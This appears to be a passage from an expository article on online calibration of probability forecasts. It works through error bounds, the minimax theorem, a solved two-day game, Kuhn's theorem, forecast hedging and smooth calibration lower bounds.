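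Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound. When the chance of rain is 0.32 every day, the forecaster uses a single bin for all 1,000 days. The expected squared gap is 30² + 217.6 = 1,117.6, so the expected Q_T is about 0.0011. When Nature draws each day's chance from the whole of [0,1], the forecaster uses all ten bins and the expected Q_T is about 0.0017. Neither strategy exploits the forecaster's bins in the way the bound has to allow for.

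### Tightening the squared bound

The inequality (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y² costs a factor of two, which is avoidable. Instead of separating rounding from noise, follow the whole ratio G²/n from visit to visit. Let g be the gap before the k-th visit, for k at least 2, and let r = p_t − d be that day's rounding error. The expected change in the ratio is exactly

r² + p_t(1 − p_t)/k − (g − (k − 1)r)²/(k(k − 1))

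The last term is a square with a minus sign in front of it, so it can only help. On the first visit the ratio starts from zero, and its expected value afterwards is r² + p_t(1 − p_t). Every visit therefore adds at most 1/(4N²) + 1/(4k) in expectation, and the total is half of the earlier bound:

E[Q_T] ≤ 1/(4N²) + (N/(4T))(1 + ln(T/N))

The guarantees in the table fall to about 0.017 and 0.00028. The rounding term cannot be smaller, because if the chance of rain is always on the same border between two intervals, the squared error approaches 1/(4N²) as the game gets longer.

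The logarithm also affects the choice of grid. Both versions of the squared bound are smallest when N³ × ln(T/N) is close to 2T, which gives seven midpoints for 1,000 days and 59 for a million. The bound on absolute error is smallest with 16 and 159 midpoints, respectively. The number of midpoints should still grow roughly like T^(1/3), but the grid should be coarser for squared error. With the best choice of N, the forecaster's cumulative squared error is at most of order T^(1/3) × (log T)^(2/3).

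Hart's proof gives a tighter bound on the absolute error than the squared bound does. Since E[K_T]² ≤ E[Q_T], taking the square root of the squared bound also bounds E[K_T]. For N = 10 and T = 1,000, the halved bound gives about 0.13 this way, compared with 0.10 from Hart's argument. The gap widens in longer games because the first bound still contains the square root of a logarithm, which Hart's does not.

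*Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* uses the same reply and the same inequality for splitting the error, but it bounds a measure that penalises errors more heavily for forecasts near 0 and 1. A wrong forecast of 0.01 can incur a very large penalty under that measure, so bounding the average square of the noise is not enough. The proof instead uses Freedman's inequality, which bounds the probability of large deviations and is tighter when the daily variance is small. The resulting bound on the cumulative error is of order T^(1/3) × (log T)^(5/3), and it also applies to cumulative squared error. For squared error alone, the visit-by-visit calculation is shorter and gives a bound with fewer logarithmic factors.

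A forecaster who does not know Nature's strategy can reach a similar rate. Foster and Hart prove a bound of the same form for this case, and *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm whose cumulative squared error is about T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

### Why rounding is not the best reply

Rounding is a good reply but not the best one. It makes today's forecast as accurate as the list allows without adjusting for the gaps that have already built up, and sometimes a less accurate forecast leaves a better record.

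The forecaster from the earlier example has a gap of −0.75 after forecasting 0.25 on three dry days. Suppose one day remains, the chance of rain is 0.32, and she has not yet used 0.35. If she rounds to 0.35, she opens a new bin, whose gap will be 0.65 if it rains and −0.35 if it does not. This adds 0.32 × 0.65 + 0.68 × 0.35 = 0.446 to the expected cumulative absolute error. If she forecasts 0.25 instead, rain will close the old gap and a dry day will widen it to −1. The expected size of the gap is then 0.68, so the cumulative error falls by 0.07 on average. She therefore does better with 0.25, even though 0.35 is closer to the true chance of rain. The same holds if the payoff is squared error.

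*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* shows that a forecaster must depart from the truth in some such way to improve on the N³ rate. In its example, the chance of rain cycles repeatedly through numbers between 1/4 and 3/4, spaced ε apart, and the forecaster learns each day's chance before making her forecast. If the average squared distance between her forecasts and the true chances is at most ε² in expectation, she needs on the order of 1/ε³ days to bring her expected K_T down to ε, however she chooses her forecasts.

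The rounding reply satisfies this condition with ε = 1/N, since its squared distance from the truth is at most 1/(4N²). So in this example, no other reply that stays comparably close to the truth can reduce the N³ days by more than a constant factor. Announcing the exact chances does not help either. It removes the rounding error, but there are still about 1/ε different forecasts, and each needs about 1/ε² days for the noise to average out.

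The forecaster's expected K_T is at least the average noise in her bins minus the root-mean-square distance between her forecasts and the truth. She can try to cancel the noise with bias, but the limit on her distance from the truth also limits how much she can cancel. She could reduce the noise by pooling days into fewer, fuller bins, but then she would have to give the same forecast on days with very different chances of rain, which would also take her beyond the limit.

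A forecaster who aims only for calibration need not respect such a limit. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* notes that the number of days needed for plain calibration is now known to grow more slowly than 1/ε³, the first improvement in nearly thirty years. In the better replies behind this result, the forecaster deliberately announces less accurate probabilities on some days to correct errors from earlier ones.

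## From one reply per opponent to one strategy against all

The rounding reply requires the forecaster to know Nature's strategy, which no real forecaster does. Von Neumann's minimax theorem lets her keep the same guarantee without that knowledge. Foster and Hart state the theorem as a rule about replies. In the forecasting game, where the forecaster wants a small error, the rule is:

*If the forecaster has a reply with expected error at most v to every mixed strategy of Nature, then she has a single mixed strategy with expected error at most v against all of them.*

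Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, explains the theorem in terms of who commits first. One player announces a mixed strategy, and the other answers it knowing the probabilities but not the result of the draw. Answering looks like an advantage. But in a finite game between opponents, the expected payoff under best play is the same whoever goes first. Write x for a mixed strategy of the forecaster, y for one of Nature's, and E(x, y) for the expected error. Then

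max over y of (min over x of E(x, y)) = min over x of (max over y of E(x, y))

On the left-hand side, Nature commits first and the forecaster replies, so any bound on the error of her replies also bounds this side. The right-hand side is the smallest error she can guarantee when she commits first. Both sides equal the value of the game.

### Why the order of the words matters

If every y has an x that works against it, it does not normally follow that a single x works against every y. As shown earlier, the forecaster can accurately forecast any weather sequence she knows in advance, but no deterministic rule is accurate on all sequences.

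The step is valid here because the forecaster may randomise, the game is finite, and she has a reply to Nature's mixed strategies as well as to its deterministic plans. A one-day game with two allowed forecasts, 1/4 and 3/4, shows how these conditions work together. The squared error is:

| Forecast | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 9/16 |
| 3/4 | 9/16 | 1/16 |

Each forecast is a point whose coordinates are its errors on a dry day and on a wet day. Without randomising, the forecaster has only the points (1/16, 9/16) and (9/16, 1/16). By randomising she can reach every point on the line segment between them, including (5/16, 5/16), which she gets by choosing between the two forecasts with a fair coin. Her expected error is then 5/16 whatever the weather. If nature chooses the weather with a fair coin, either forecast has an expected error of 5/16. Neither player can guarantee a better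 result, so the value of the game is 5/16.

The general proof uses the same picture with more dimensions. Each mixed strategy of the forecaster gives a list of expected errors, one for each of Nature's plans. The set of these lists is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The region where every entry is at most v is also convex. Suppose that no list lies in this region. Then a hyperplane (a flat boundary) separates the region from the set of lists.

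The hyperplane assigns a weight to each of Nature's plans. No weight can be negative, because the region extends indefinitely towards smaller entries and would otherwise cross the hyperplane. After rescaling, the weights add up to 1, so they form a mixed strategy of Nature. Every list averages more than v against this strategy, so the forecaster has no reply with expected error at most v. This contradicts the premise, so at least one of her lists has all its entries at or below v.

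*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018 lectures) proves the minimax theorem another way, using linear programming. The problem of the player who commits first is a linear program, and the other player's problem is its dual. A linear program and its dual have the same optimal value, so the theorem follows.

### Two games in which the step fails

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) gives the usual payoffs, in which the first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not:

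| First player | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 |

The first player always wins if she knows which side her opponent will show, but always loses if she must commit to a side herself. So she has a winning reply to each of her opponent's choices but no single choice that wins against both.

If both players may randomise, the value is 0. She can guarantee 0 by tossing her coin, and she cannot guarantee more, because every reply earns 0 on average against an opponent who tosses his. Having a winning reply to each deterministic opponent therefore does not let her guarantee a win. Similarly, the forecaster needs more than a good reply to each fixed sequence of weather. In the one-day game, she can achieve an error of 1/16 when she knows the weather, but the smallest error she can guarantee is 5/16.

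Randomising does not help in the larger number game, where the players have infinitely many whole numbers to choose from. If the opponent names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, a player who knows this can name 11 and win with probability 1,023/1,024. Whichever player knows the other's strategy can bring her chance of winning as close to 1 as she likes, so the two sides of the minimax equation are 0 and 1, the largest possible gap, as Holzman notes.

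Holzman also proves that a game that ends in a win or a loss can have a gap, either as it stands or after some plans are deleted, only if deleting plans can turn it into a copy of the larger number game. A finite game cannot contain such a copy, so the fixed horizon and the finite list of forecasts rule out a gap.

### One guarantee for each measure of error

Suppose the payoff is K_T, the forecaster uses N midpoints, and the game lasts at least N³ days. For each strategy of Nature, she can keep the expected K_T to at most 1/N by rounding. The minimax theorem then gives Hart's result that she has one mixed strategy whose expected K_T is at most 1/N against every strategy of Nature. With ten midpoints and 1,000 days, for example, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee an expected K_T of at most 0.10.

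Foster cited the argument in 1999 as a personal communication from 1995. Hart's formal version appeared in print in 2025, in a volume for the hundredth birthday of the mathematician David Gale.

The theorem also applies to Q_T. Rounding gives an expected Q_T of at most 1/(4N²) + (N/(4T))(1 + ln(T/N)), so the forecaster has one mixed strategy with the same bound against every opponent. For ten midpoints and 1,000 days, the bound is about 0.017. Foster and Vohra also use squared error for this argument in their 2011 survey. Their Nature picks the whole sequence of weather in advance, so it has 2^T plans, but they note that the proof is the same if Nature can react.

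These are two applications of the theorem, and they may produce two different strategies. A forecaster who wants both guarantees at once can combine the measures in a single payoff:

K_T/0.10 + Q_T/0.017

The rounding reply keeps the expected value of each term at or below 1, so it keeps the expected sum at or below 2. By the minimax theorem, one mixed strategy keeps the expected sum at or below 2 against every opponent. Neither term can be negative, so under this strategy the expected K_T is at most 0.20 and the expected Q_T is at most 0.034, twice the bounds for the rounding reply.

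### A two-day game solved in full

With two midpoints and two days, the game is small enough to solve by hand. The payoff is the cumulative squared error 2Q_T, which is the sum of G(d)²/n(d) over the bins. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) calls games like this one, with simultaneous moves and a known history, "stacked matrix games", because each record of play leads to a new table. We solve them by starting with the tables for the last day and working backwards.

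Four records are possible after the first day, and each has its own table for the second. The entries are the final cumulative errors.

| First day | Second forecast | Second day dry | Second day wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, dry | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/4, dry | 3/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/4, wet | 1/4 | 1/8 | 9/8 |
| 1/4, wet | 3/4 | 9/8 | 5/8 |
| 3/4, wet | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 3/4, wet | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
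| 3/4, dry | 3/4 | 9/8 | 1/8 |
| 3/4, dry | 1/4 | 5/8 | 9/8 |

If the forecaster said 1/4 and the day was dry, the gap in that bin is −1/4. If she repeats 1/4, the gap becomes −1/2 on a dry day and +1/2 on a wet one, so the error is (1/2)²/2 = 1/8 either way. If she switches to 3/4, the error is 1/8 if it rains and 5/8 if it does not, so she should repeat 1/4.

If she said 1/4 and it rained, the gap is +3/4 and her choice is harder. Forecasting 1/4 again reduces the gap to 1/2 if the second day is dry, but raises it to 3/2 if it is wet. Switching to 3/4 keeps the old error of 9/16 and adds 9/16 if the day is dry or 1/16 if it is wet. If she chooses either forecast with certainty, Nature can make the error 9/8.

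She therefore repeats 1/4 with some probability q and switches otherwise. Her expected error is

- q × 1/8 + (1 − q) × 9/8 = (9 − 8q)/8 if the second day is dry
- q × 9/8 + (1 − q) × 5/8 = (5 + 4q)/8 if it is wet.

The two are equal at 19/24 when q = 1/3, and any other q makes one of them larger. Nature can keep her from doing better by making it rain with probability 2/3, because both of her forecasts then have an expected error of 19/24.

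The cases after a first forecast of 3/4 are mirror images. She repeats 3/4 after a wet day, and after a dry day she repeats it with probability 1/3 and says 1/4 with probability 2/3.

Now replace each second-day table by its value, which gives the table for the first day:

| First forecast | First day dry | First day wet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/8 | 19/24 |
| 3/4 | 19/24 | 1/8 |

By symmetry, both players toss a fair coin. The value of the game is (1/8 + 19/24)/2 = 11/24, so the expected Q_T is 11/48, or about 0.229. For two midpoints and two days, the general bound from the rounding reply is 5/16, or about 0.313. A forecaster who did not randomise could guarantee only that Q_T is at most 9/16.

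With this strategy, the forecaster's expected error is the same against every opponent. For example, suppose both days are wet. She says 1/4 on both days with probability 1/6, for an error of 9/8; 1/4 and then 3/4 with probability 1/3, for an error of 5/8; and 3/4 on both days with probability 1/2, for an error of 1/8. Her expected error is therefore 11/24.

### From a lottery over plans to daily forecasts

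Working backwards gave the forecaster her probabilities one day at a time. The minimax theorem gives her something less convenient, a lottery over complete plans, which she would draw once before the first day and then follow to the end. In the two-day game the best strategy takes this form:

| Plan | Probability |
|---|---|
| Say 1/4 on both days | 1/6 |
| Say 3/4 on both days | 1/6 |
| Say 1/4, then 3/4 after a wet day or 1/4 after a dry one | 1/3 |
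| Say 3/4, then 3/4 after a wet day or 1/4 after a dry one | 1/3 |

Kuhn's theorem, from 1953, lets her replace this lottery with separate random choices each day. The forecaster calculates her daily probabilities in the same way that she worked out the chance of rain from Nature's lottery. She keeps the plans that would have produced her past forecasts, given the past weather, and discards the others:

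probability of forecasting d today = (probability of the surviving plans that forecast d today) / (probability of all surviving plans)

Suppose she said 1/4 and it rained. Two plans fit this history. The plan of always saying 1/4 had probability 1/6, and the plan of starting with 1/4 and then following the weather had probability 1/3. The second plan gives 3/4 after rain, so she now says 3/4 with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, as before.

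The two forms are equivalent in general. When the daily probabilities along any record are multiplied, each day's denominator cancels the previous day's numerator, leaving the total probability of the plans that agree with the whole record. Sakos (2025) proves the theorem by this induction in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*. Each record is therefore as likely under the daily procedure as under the lottery, whatever Nature does, so the expected error is the same. If a record is impossible under the lottery, the denominator is zero and she can forecast anything.

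The result is a forecasting procedure, a rule that gives a probability for each allowed forecast after every history, based on the forecaster's own past forecasts as well as the weather. Kuhn's condition, called perfect recall, is that a player remembers everything she knew and chose at earlier moves. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks omit. If every lottery over plans has an equivalent daily procedure, the player must have perfect recall.

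*Games in Extensive Form*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, gives the example of a player who moves left or right twice but cannot remember her first move when she makes the second. She can make sure that her moves always match by tossing one coin at the start to choose between the plans "left twice" and "right twice". Tossing a coin separately for each move would not guarantee a match.

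The two-day game shows how much such forgetting would hurt a forecaster. Suppose she remembers yesterday's weather but not her forecast, while Nature remembers both. If she randomises separately each day, she should forecast 3/4 with probability 2/3 after a wet day, whatever she forecast before. If she could remember that her first forecast was 3/4, she would do better to repeat it for certain. The smallest expected cumulative error she can guarantee therefore rises from 11/24 to 13/24. She could still guarantee 11/24 by choosing a complete plan at random in advance and writing it down, since the plans depend only on the weather.

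### Expectation, horizon and secrecy

The guarantee bounds an average over the forecaster's random draws, and over Nature's if it randomises too. A particular record can be much worse. In the two-day game, if both days are wet, she has a one-in-six chance of finishing with a Q_T of 9/16, the worst possible result.

Foster and Vohra use Markov's inequality to turn their bound on the average error into a bound on the probability of a large error. By this inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its expected value divided by that level. With ten midpoints and 1,000 days, the expected K_T is at most 0.10, so K_T reaches 0.3 with probability at most 1/3. The strategy for squared error gives a better limit. K_T can reach 0.3 only if Q_T reaches 0.09, which has probability at most about 18% when the expected Q_T is about 0.017.

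The two-day game also shows why the bound covers only the final day. The forecaster's expected squared error after the first day is 5/16, above the 11/48 she guarantees after the second day.

Nature cannot beat the bound even if it knows the forecaster's procedure, because the theorem covers every strategy of Nature, including the best reply to that procedure. But if Nature saw each forecast before choosing the weather, it could force an error of 9/16 in the two-day game, and randomising would not help the forecaster. Whether Nature sees the forecast first also matters for procedures computed day by day.

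### Existence without a construction

The minimax proof shows that a good strategy exists but does not construct it. If there were no such strategy, Nature would have a mixed strategy without a good reply. The forecaster cannot obtain the strategy by averaging her replies to different opponents, because the theorem gives no weights for the average. Dai and Fishelson, who still relied on the minimax step for a new bound in October 2026, name the lack of an efficient algorithm as a limitation of the approach.

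Linear programming can in principle find the strategy, since it solves any payoff table in time polynomial in the table's size, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* explains. But the table of complete plans is far too large to write down, even for ten days.

Working backwards takes far less computation, because each daily table has only ten rows and two columns. The forecaster can also treat two records as one if they have the same numbers of wet and dry days in every bin, since the same errors can follow from both. With ten midpoints, this leaves 10,015,005 small tables for ten days, which a computer can handle easily, but about 5 × 10^41 for the 1,000 days that Hart's guarantee of 0.10 requires.

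## Computing the forecast day by day

In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart solve one small table a day instead of working backwards, so a 1,000-day game needs only 1,000 tables. Each morning the forecaster looks at the record so far and chooses her odds so that the cumulative squared error rises very little on average, whatever the weather turns out to be. She does not look ahead to later days or need to know when the game will end.

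### Hedging today's error against past errors

Write e(d) for the error of bin d with its sign, which is the frequency of rain in the bin minus the forecast:

e(d) = ā(d) − d = G(d)/n(d)

If she has not yet used a forecast d, then e(d) = 0. If she announces d today, today's error is a − d, which is positive on a wet day and negative on a dry one. The product e(d) × (a − d) is negative when today's error and the past error have opposite signs, in which case today's weather moves the bin's frequency of wet days back towards its forecast.

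The forecaster would like this product to be negative in either weather. A single forecast rarely achieves that, because if rain would repair a bin, a dry day would damage it. She therefore randomises and controls the average. *Forecast hedging* means choosing a random forecast c such that

E[e(c) × (a − c)] ≤ ε × E|e(c)| for both a = 0 and a = 1

The number ε is the precision of the hedge. The word "hedge" comes from finance, where investors hedge by holding assets that offset each other's losses.

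Suppose she uses five midpoints and has announced each of them on 20 days.

| Forecast d | Rainy days out of 20 | Error e(d) | Product if dry | Product if wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | +0.10 | −0.010 | +0.090 |
| 0.3 | 9 | +0.15 | −0.045 | +0.105 |
| 0.5 | 8 | −0.10 | +0.050 | −0.050 |
| 0.7 | 10 | −0.20 | +0.140 | −0.060 |
| 0.9 | 16 | −0.10 | +0.090 | −0.010 |

Every row has one positive entry, so no single forecast is safe. But if she says 0.3 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, the average product is 0.012 whether the day is dry or wet. The average size of e(c) is 0.12, so the precision of this hedge is 0.012/0.12 = 0.1, half the distance between neighbouring midpoints.

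The forecaster uses this calculation only to protect her past calibration record, not to predict the weather, so Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better word than "forecasting".

### Why a hedge always exists

The existence proof repeats the minimax argument in miniature. In a one-day game, the forecaster picks a midpoint d, Nature picks the weather a, and the payoff, which she wants to keep small, is

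e(d) × (a − d) − |e(d)|/(2N)

The table has N rows and two columns. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the chance of rain, p. If she rounds p to the nearest midpoint d, her expected payoff is e(d) × (p − d) − |e(d)|/(2N), which is never positive because p is within 1/(2N) of d. Since she has such a reply to every p, the minimax theorem guarantees a single way of randomizing her forecast that keeps her expected payoff at or below zero whether or not it rains. This satisfies the hedging condition with ε = 1/(2N).

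Foster and Hart call the general result the *outgoing minimax theorem*. It also covers outcomes with several dimensions, such as rain, snow and dry weather. If the outcomes have m dimensions, the forecaster needs to randomise among at most m + 3 forecasts. If the only outcomes are rain and no rain, she needs at most two neighbouring forecasts, which leads to an explicit formula.

In general, the forecaster can find the hedge by solving a linear programme. The unknowns are the N probabilities and a number v, and the programme minimises v while keeping the expected payoff in each column at or below v. For the table of five midpoints, the solution is the pair of probabilities given above, 0.4 and 0.6, with v = 0. Nature's best strategy in that game is to make it rain with probability 0.4, the border between the intervals with midpoints 0.3 and 0.5, where rounding is least accurate.

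### The running total

To see that daily hedging produces calibration, follow the running total

X_t = Σ n(d) × e(d)²

which is the cumulative squared error after t days, or t times Q_t. If the forecaster announces d, only the term for that bin changes. Let k be the number of days in the bin once today is included, and let e(d) and ā(d) be the values before today. Then

change in X = [2e(d) × (a − d) − e(d)²] + (a − ā(d))²/k

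On the first visit to a bin, e(d) is zero and d takes the place of ā(d).

The hedge keeps the expected value of the part in square brackets at or below the average of 2ε|e(c)| − e(c)². This average is at most ε², because (ε − |e(c)|)² is never negative. The bracketed part therefore adds at most ε² a day in expectation, or Tε² over the game.

Hedging does not control the last term, but a and ā(d) both lie between 0 and 1, so the term is at most 1/k, which shrinks as the bin fills. Over all visits to one bin, these terms sum to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n(d), which grows logarithmically in n(d).

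In the example with five midpoints, the hedged part averages 0.009 whether the day is wet or dry, just under the limit of 0.01. The last term averages about 0.016 if the day is wet and 0.008 if it is dry. With 200 days in each bin instead of 20, the last term would be about a tenth as large.

Foster and Hart state only the limit in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*: as the game goes on, the expected K_T cannot stay above ε by any fixed amount. But the constants in their proof also give a bound for a game of finite length. They allow the difference in the last term to be as large as 2, so its square can be 4, and they bound the harmonic sum by ln T + 2. For a list of I forecasts, this gives

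E[T × Q_T] ≤ Tε² + 4I(ln T + 2)

With N midpoints, I = N and ε = 1/(2N), so the first term is T/(4N²). If N is close to T^(1/3), the first term is about T^(1/3)/4 and the second is about 4T^(1/3)(ln T + 2), so the cumulative squared error is of order T^(1/3) log T. A forecaster who knows nothing about Nature's strategy therefore achieves the same power of T as one who knows it and rounds the true probabilities.

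For short games, the constants in the bound matter more than the power of T. With ten midpoints and 1,000 days, the bound on the expected Q_T is about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 she could guarantee by saying 50% every day. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart use the same proof with the tighter limit of 1 on the difference and get the bound Tε² + I(ln T + 1). Dividing this by T gives 0.082 for the same game.

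A different payoff in the daily game improves the constant again. Let the payoff be the whole change in the running total minus an allowance of 1/(4k), where k is the number of days that the chosen bin will contain after today. If the forecaster knows the chance of rain and rounds it, her expected payoff is at most 1/(4N²), by the visit-by-visit calculation for the rounding reply. The minimax theorem then gives her a random forecast with the same guarantee in both kinds of weather. Adding up the allowances over the game gives

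E[T × Q_T] ≤ T/(4N²) + (N/4)(1 + ln(T/N)) for T ≥ N

This is exactly the bound that the minimax theorem gave for the game as a whole, but she can now compute her forecasts.

| Daily game | Bound on E[Q_T], N = 10, T = 1,000 | Bound on E[Q_T], N = 100, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging, constants from the 2021 proof | 0.36 | 0.0064 |
| Hedging, constants from *Calibeating* | 0.082 | 0.0015 |
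| Whole change minus 1/(4k) | 0.017 | 0.00028 |

The two-day game with midpoints 1/4 and 3/4 shows the difference between the two payoffs. Suppose the forecaster said 1/4 on the first day and it rained. Since 3/4 has no past error, the hedging condition permits her to announce it with certainty, and a dry day then raises the cumulative error to 9/8. If the payoff is the whole change minus the allowance, she repeats 1/4 with probability 1/3, which is optimal and limits the expected error to 19/24. In this small game, a forecaster who uses the second payoff plays the whole optimal strategy without ever looking ahead.

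The weights n(d) in the running total give a tighter limit on K_T. Foster and Hart point out that with a hedge of precision ε, the simpler sum of squared gaps, Σ G(d)², only limits K_T to about ε√I in the long run. With 100 midpoints that limit is 0.05, compared with 0.005 for the weighted total.

### What the daily procedure adds

The forecaster needs to remember only the number of days and the number of rainy days in each bin.

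Her guarantee holds after every day, because nothing in the proof depends on when the game ends. The strategy from the whole-game minimax theorem guarantees a small error only on the final day. She still has to choose the number of midpoints, but she can increase it over time. *Calibeating* gives the conditions: each new list must contain the old one, the spacing must shrink to zero, and the number of forecasts in the list must grow more slowly than the number of days. Midpoint grids satisfy the first condition if N triples each time, since the midpoint of an interval is also the midpoint of its middle third. Doubling N would not work, because the old midpoints would become borders. With such lists, the expected calibration error goes to zero without restarts.

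The long-run result holds with probability one, not only on average. Foster and Hart apply a law of large numbers for dependent random variables to the hedged terms and conclude that K_T eventually stays below any given level above ε. An unlucky run of forecasts can still push K_T above that level in a short record.

### When Nature sees the forecast first

All of this assumes that Nature chooses the weather without seeing today's forecast. That is reasonable for rain, but less so if the event is another person's decision and the forecast is public. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2022) call a forecast "leaky" if the other player learns it before acting.

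The randomised procedure fails if Nature learns the forecast before choosing the weather. In the example with five midpoints, Nature can make it rain after a forecast of 0.3 and keep it dry after 0.5. The average product is then 0.4 × 0.105 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.072, six times what the hedge allows. If Nature makes it rain exactly when the announced forecast is below one half, K_T is at least 1/2 for any procedure, randomised or not.

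A forecaster whose forecasts leak can guarantee only a weaker kind of calibration. K_T is very sensitive to small changes in the forecasts, as Foster and Hart show with a record of 300 days. The forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on the other 100, of which 80 are rainy. K_T is about 0.33, because it rained on 5% of the days in the first bin and 80% of the days in the second. Yet all the forecasts were close to 30%, and it rained on exactly 30% of the 300 days.

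*Smooth calibration* pools days with nearby forecasts before comparing them with the weather, giving less weight to forecasts that are further away. The threshold opponent can then no longer force a large smoothed error. The forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%, which makes the weather alternate between dry and wet. It rains on half the days, and every forecast is close to 50%, so the smoothed error is close to zero even though K_T is still about one half.

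As with scoring by interval, pooling can hide errors that matter to a traveller who takes an umbrella only above a fixed threshold. Foster and Hart reply that near the threshold, taking the umbrella and leaving it are about equally good for her, so she can switch gradually from one to the other. She then treats 29.99% and 30.01% almost alike, and needs only the pooled forecast of 30% to be accurate.

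### A deterministic forecast for pooled bins

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* introduces a version called *continuous calibration*, which implies smooth calibration and has a simpler proof. Instead of putting each day in a single bin, it divides the day among several, in shares that change continuously with the forecast. With bins centred at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, for example, a forecast of 0.32 could go 80% to the bin at 0.3 and 20% to the bin at 0.4. If w_i(c) is the share of forecast c that goes to bin i, the gap of the bin is

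H_i = Σ w_i(c_t) × (a_t − c_t) over all days

and the calibration error is (1/T) Σ |H_i|. For the 300-day record, this comes to about 0.0004. The forecaster is continuously calibrated if the error goes to zero for every continuous way of dividing the days.

For a fixed set of such bins, she can achieve this without randomising. She computes the weighted gap

φ(c) = Σ w_i(c) × H_i

for each possible forecast c, using the gaps from past days. If φ(0) is zero or negative, she says 0. If φ(1) is zero or positive, she says 1. Otherwise φ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and since it is continuous it must be zero somewhere between them. She announces a point where it is zero.

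In each case φ(c) × (a − c) is at most zero, whether or not it rains. Each day the sum of the squared gaps changes by 2φ(c) × (a − c) plus a term of at most 1, so after T days the sum is at most T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error for I bins is then at most √(I/T). With 11 bins and 10,000 days, it is at most 0.033. This bound holds for every record, not just on average, even if Nature sees the forecast. Foster and Hart also construct one infinite set of continuous bins for which calibration guarantees calibration on every other set of continuous bins.

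### How small the smooth error can be

Several related measures change only slightly when the forecasts do. One is the *calibration distance*, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, Qiao and Zheng used a minimax argument to show that a forecaster can keep this distance to order √T. Their proof gave no practical procedure, but in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina, Roth and colleagues (2024) found a simple deterministic one.

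Their forecaster also keeps a private list of forecasts. Each day she finds two neighbouring grid points and announces either of them. After seeing the weather, she adds to the private list whichever of the two fits the record better. The private forecasts are almost calibrated, and each public forecast is within one grid step of the private one. With about √T grid points, the calibration error of the private list and the total gap between the two lists are each about √T, which gives the total of 2√T + 1.

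The *smooth calibration error* tests the forecasts with weighting functions. It is the largest value of

Σ f(c_t) × (a_t − c_t)

over all functions f that take values between −1 and 1 and never change faster than their argument. It is at most twice the calibration distance, so a forecaster can also keep it to order √T. For some time it was unclear whether she could do better. Tossing a fair coin for the weather does not settle the question. If the forecaster always says 50%, the number of rainy days typically differs from the number predicted by about √T. But Qiao and Zheng showed that she can cancel the surplus with slightly biased forecasts and reduce the error to a power of log T. The best lower bound they could prove against any forecaster was of order T^(1/3).

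Ji and Gu (2026) proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that every forecaster has an expected smooth calibration error of at least (9/155)√T against some strategy of Nature. The ideas for the proof came partly from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. For a million days the lower bound is about 58, while the deterministic procedure guarantees an error of at most 4,002. The constants are far apart, but both bounds are of order √T, so no forecaster can guarantee an error of smaller order.

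Their Nature keeps track of the surplus S, the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. While S is smaller in size than r = √T/3, the chance of rain is

1/2 + S/(4r)

so it stays between 1/4 and 3/4. If S reaches r, it rains every day from then on; if S reaches −r, it never rains again. Either way the surplus cannot shrink, and the constant weighting f = 1 or f = −1 gives an error of at least √T/3.

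To avoid this, the forecaster has to bias her forecasts. When S is positive, the chance of rain is above one half and she must forecast more rain than is likely. When S is negative, the chance is below one half and she must forecast less than is likely. Her high forecasts are therefore too high and her low forecasts too low, a pattern that the weighting f(c) = 1/2 − c detects. With a fair coin, it would hardly detect the same small corrections. Ji and Gu prove that the bound also holds when Nature must fix the whole sequence of weather in advance.

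### More than two outcomes

With three or more possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities, and the deterministic forecaster needs a *fixed point*, a point that a function maps to itself, instead of a change of sign along a line. The past gaps define an arrow at every possible forecast. Foster and Hart move each forecast along its arrow and, if it leaves the set of allowed forecasts, bring it back to the nearest allowed one. This defines a continuous function from the set to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem some forecast does not move. At that forecast, the arrow is either zero or points straight out of the set, which is why they call their results "outgoing". In both cases, the day's outcome cannot increase the past error to first order.

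The randomised forecaster only has to solve a linear programme, which takes polynomial time. Finding fixed points appears to be much harder, based on evidence from game theory.

Suppose several people play the same game repeatedly, and each forecasts the others' moves and chooses a best reply. If their forecasts are calibrated in the ordinary sense, the long-run average of their play approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' moves may depend on a common signal, such as a traffic light that is green for one driver and red for another, and no one gains by ignoring the signal. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the players choose independently, and no one gains by changing strategy alone.

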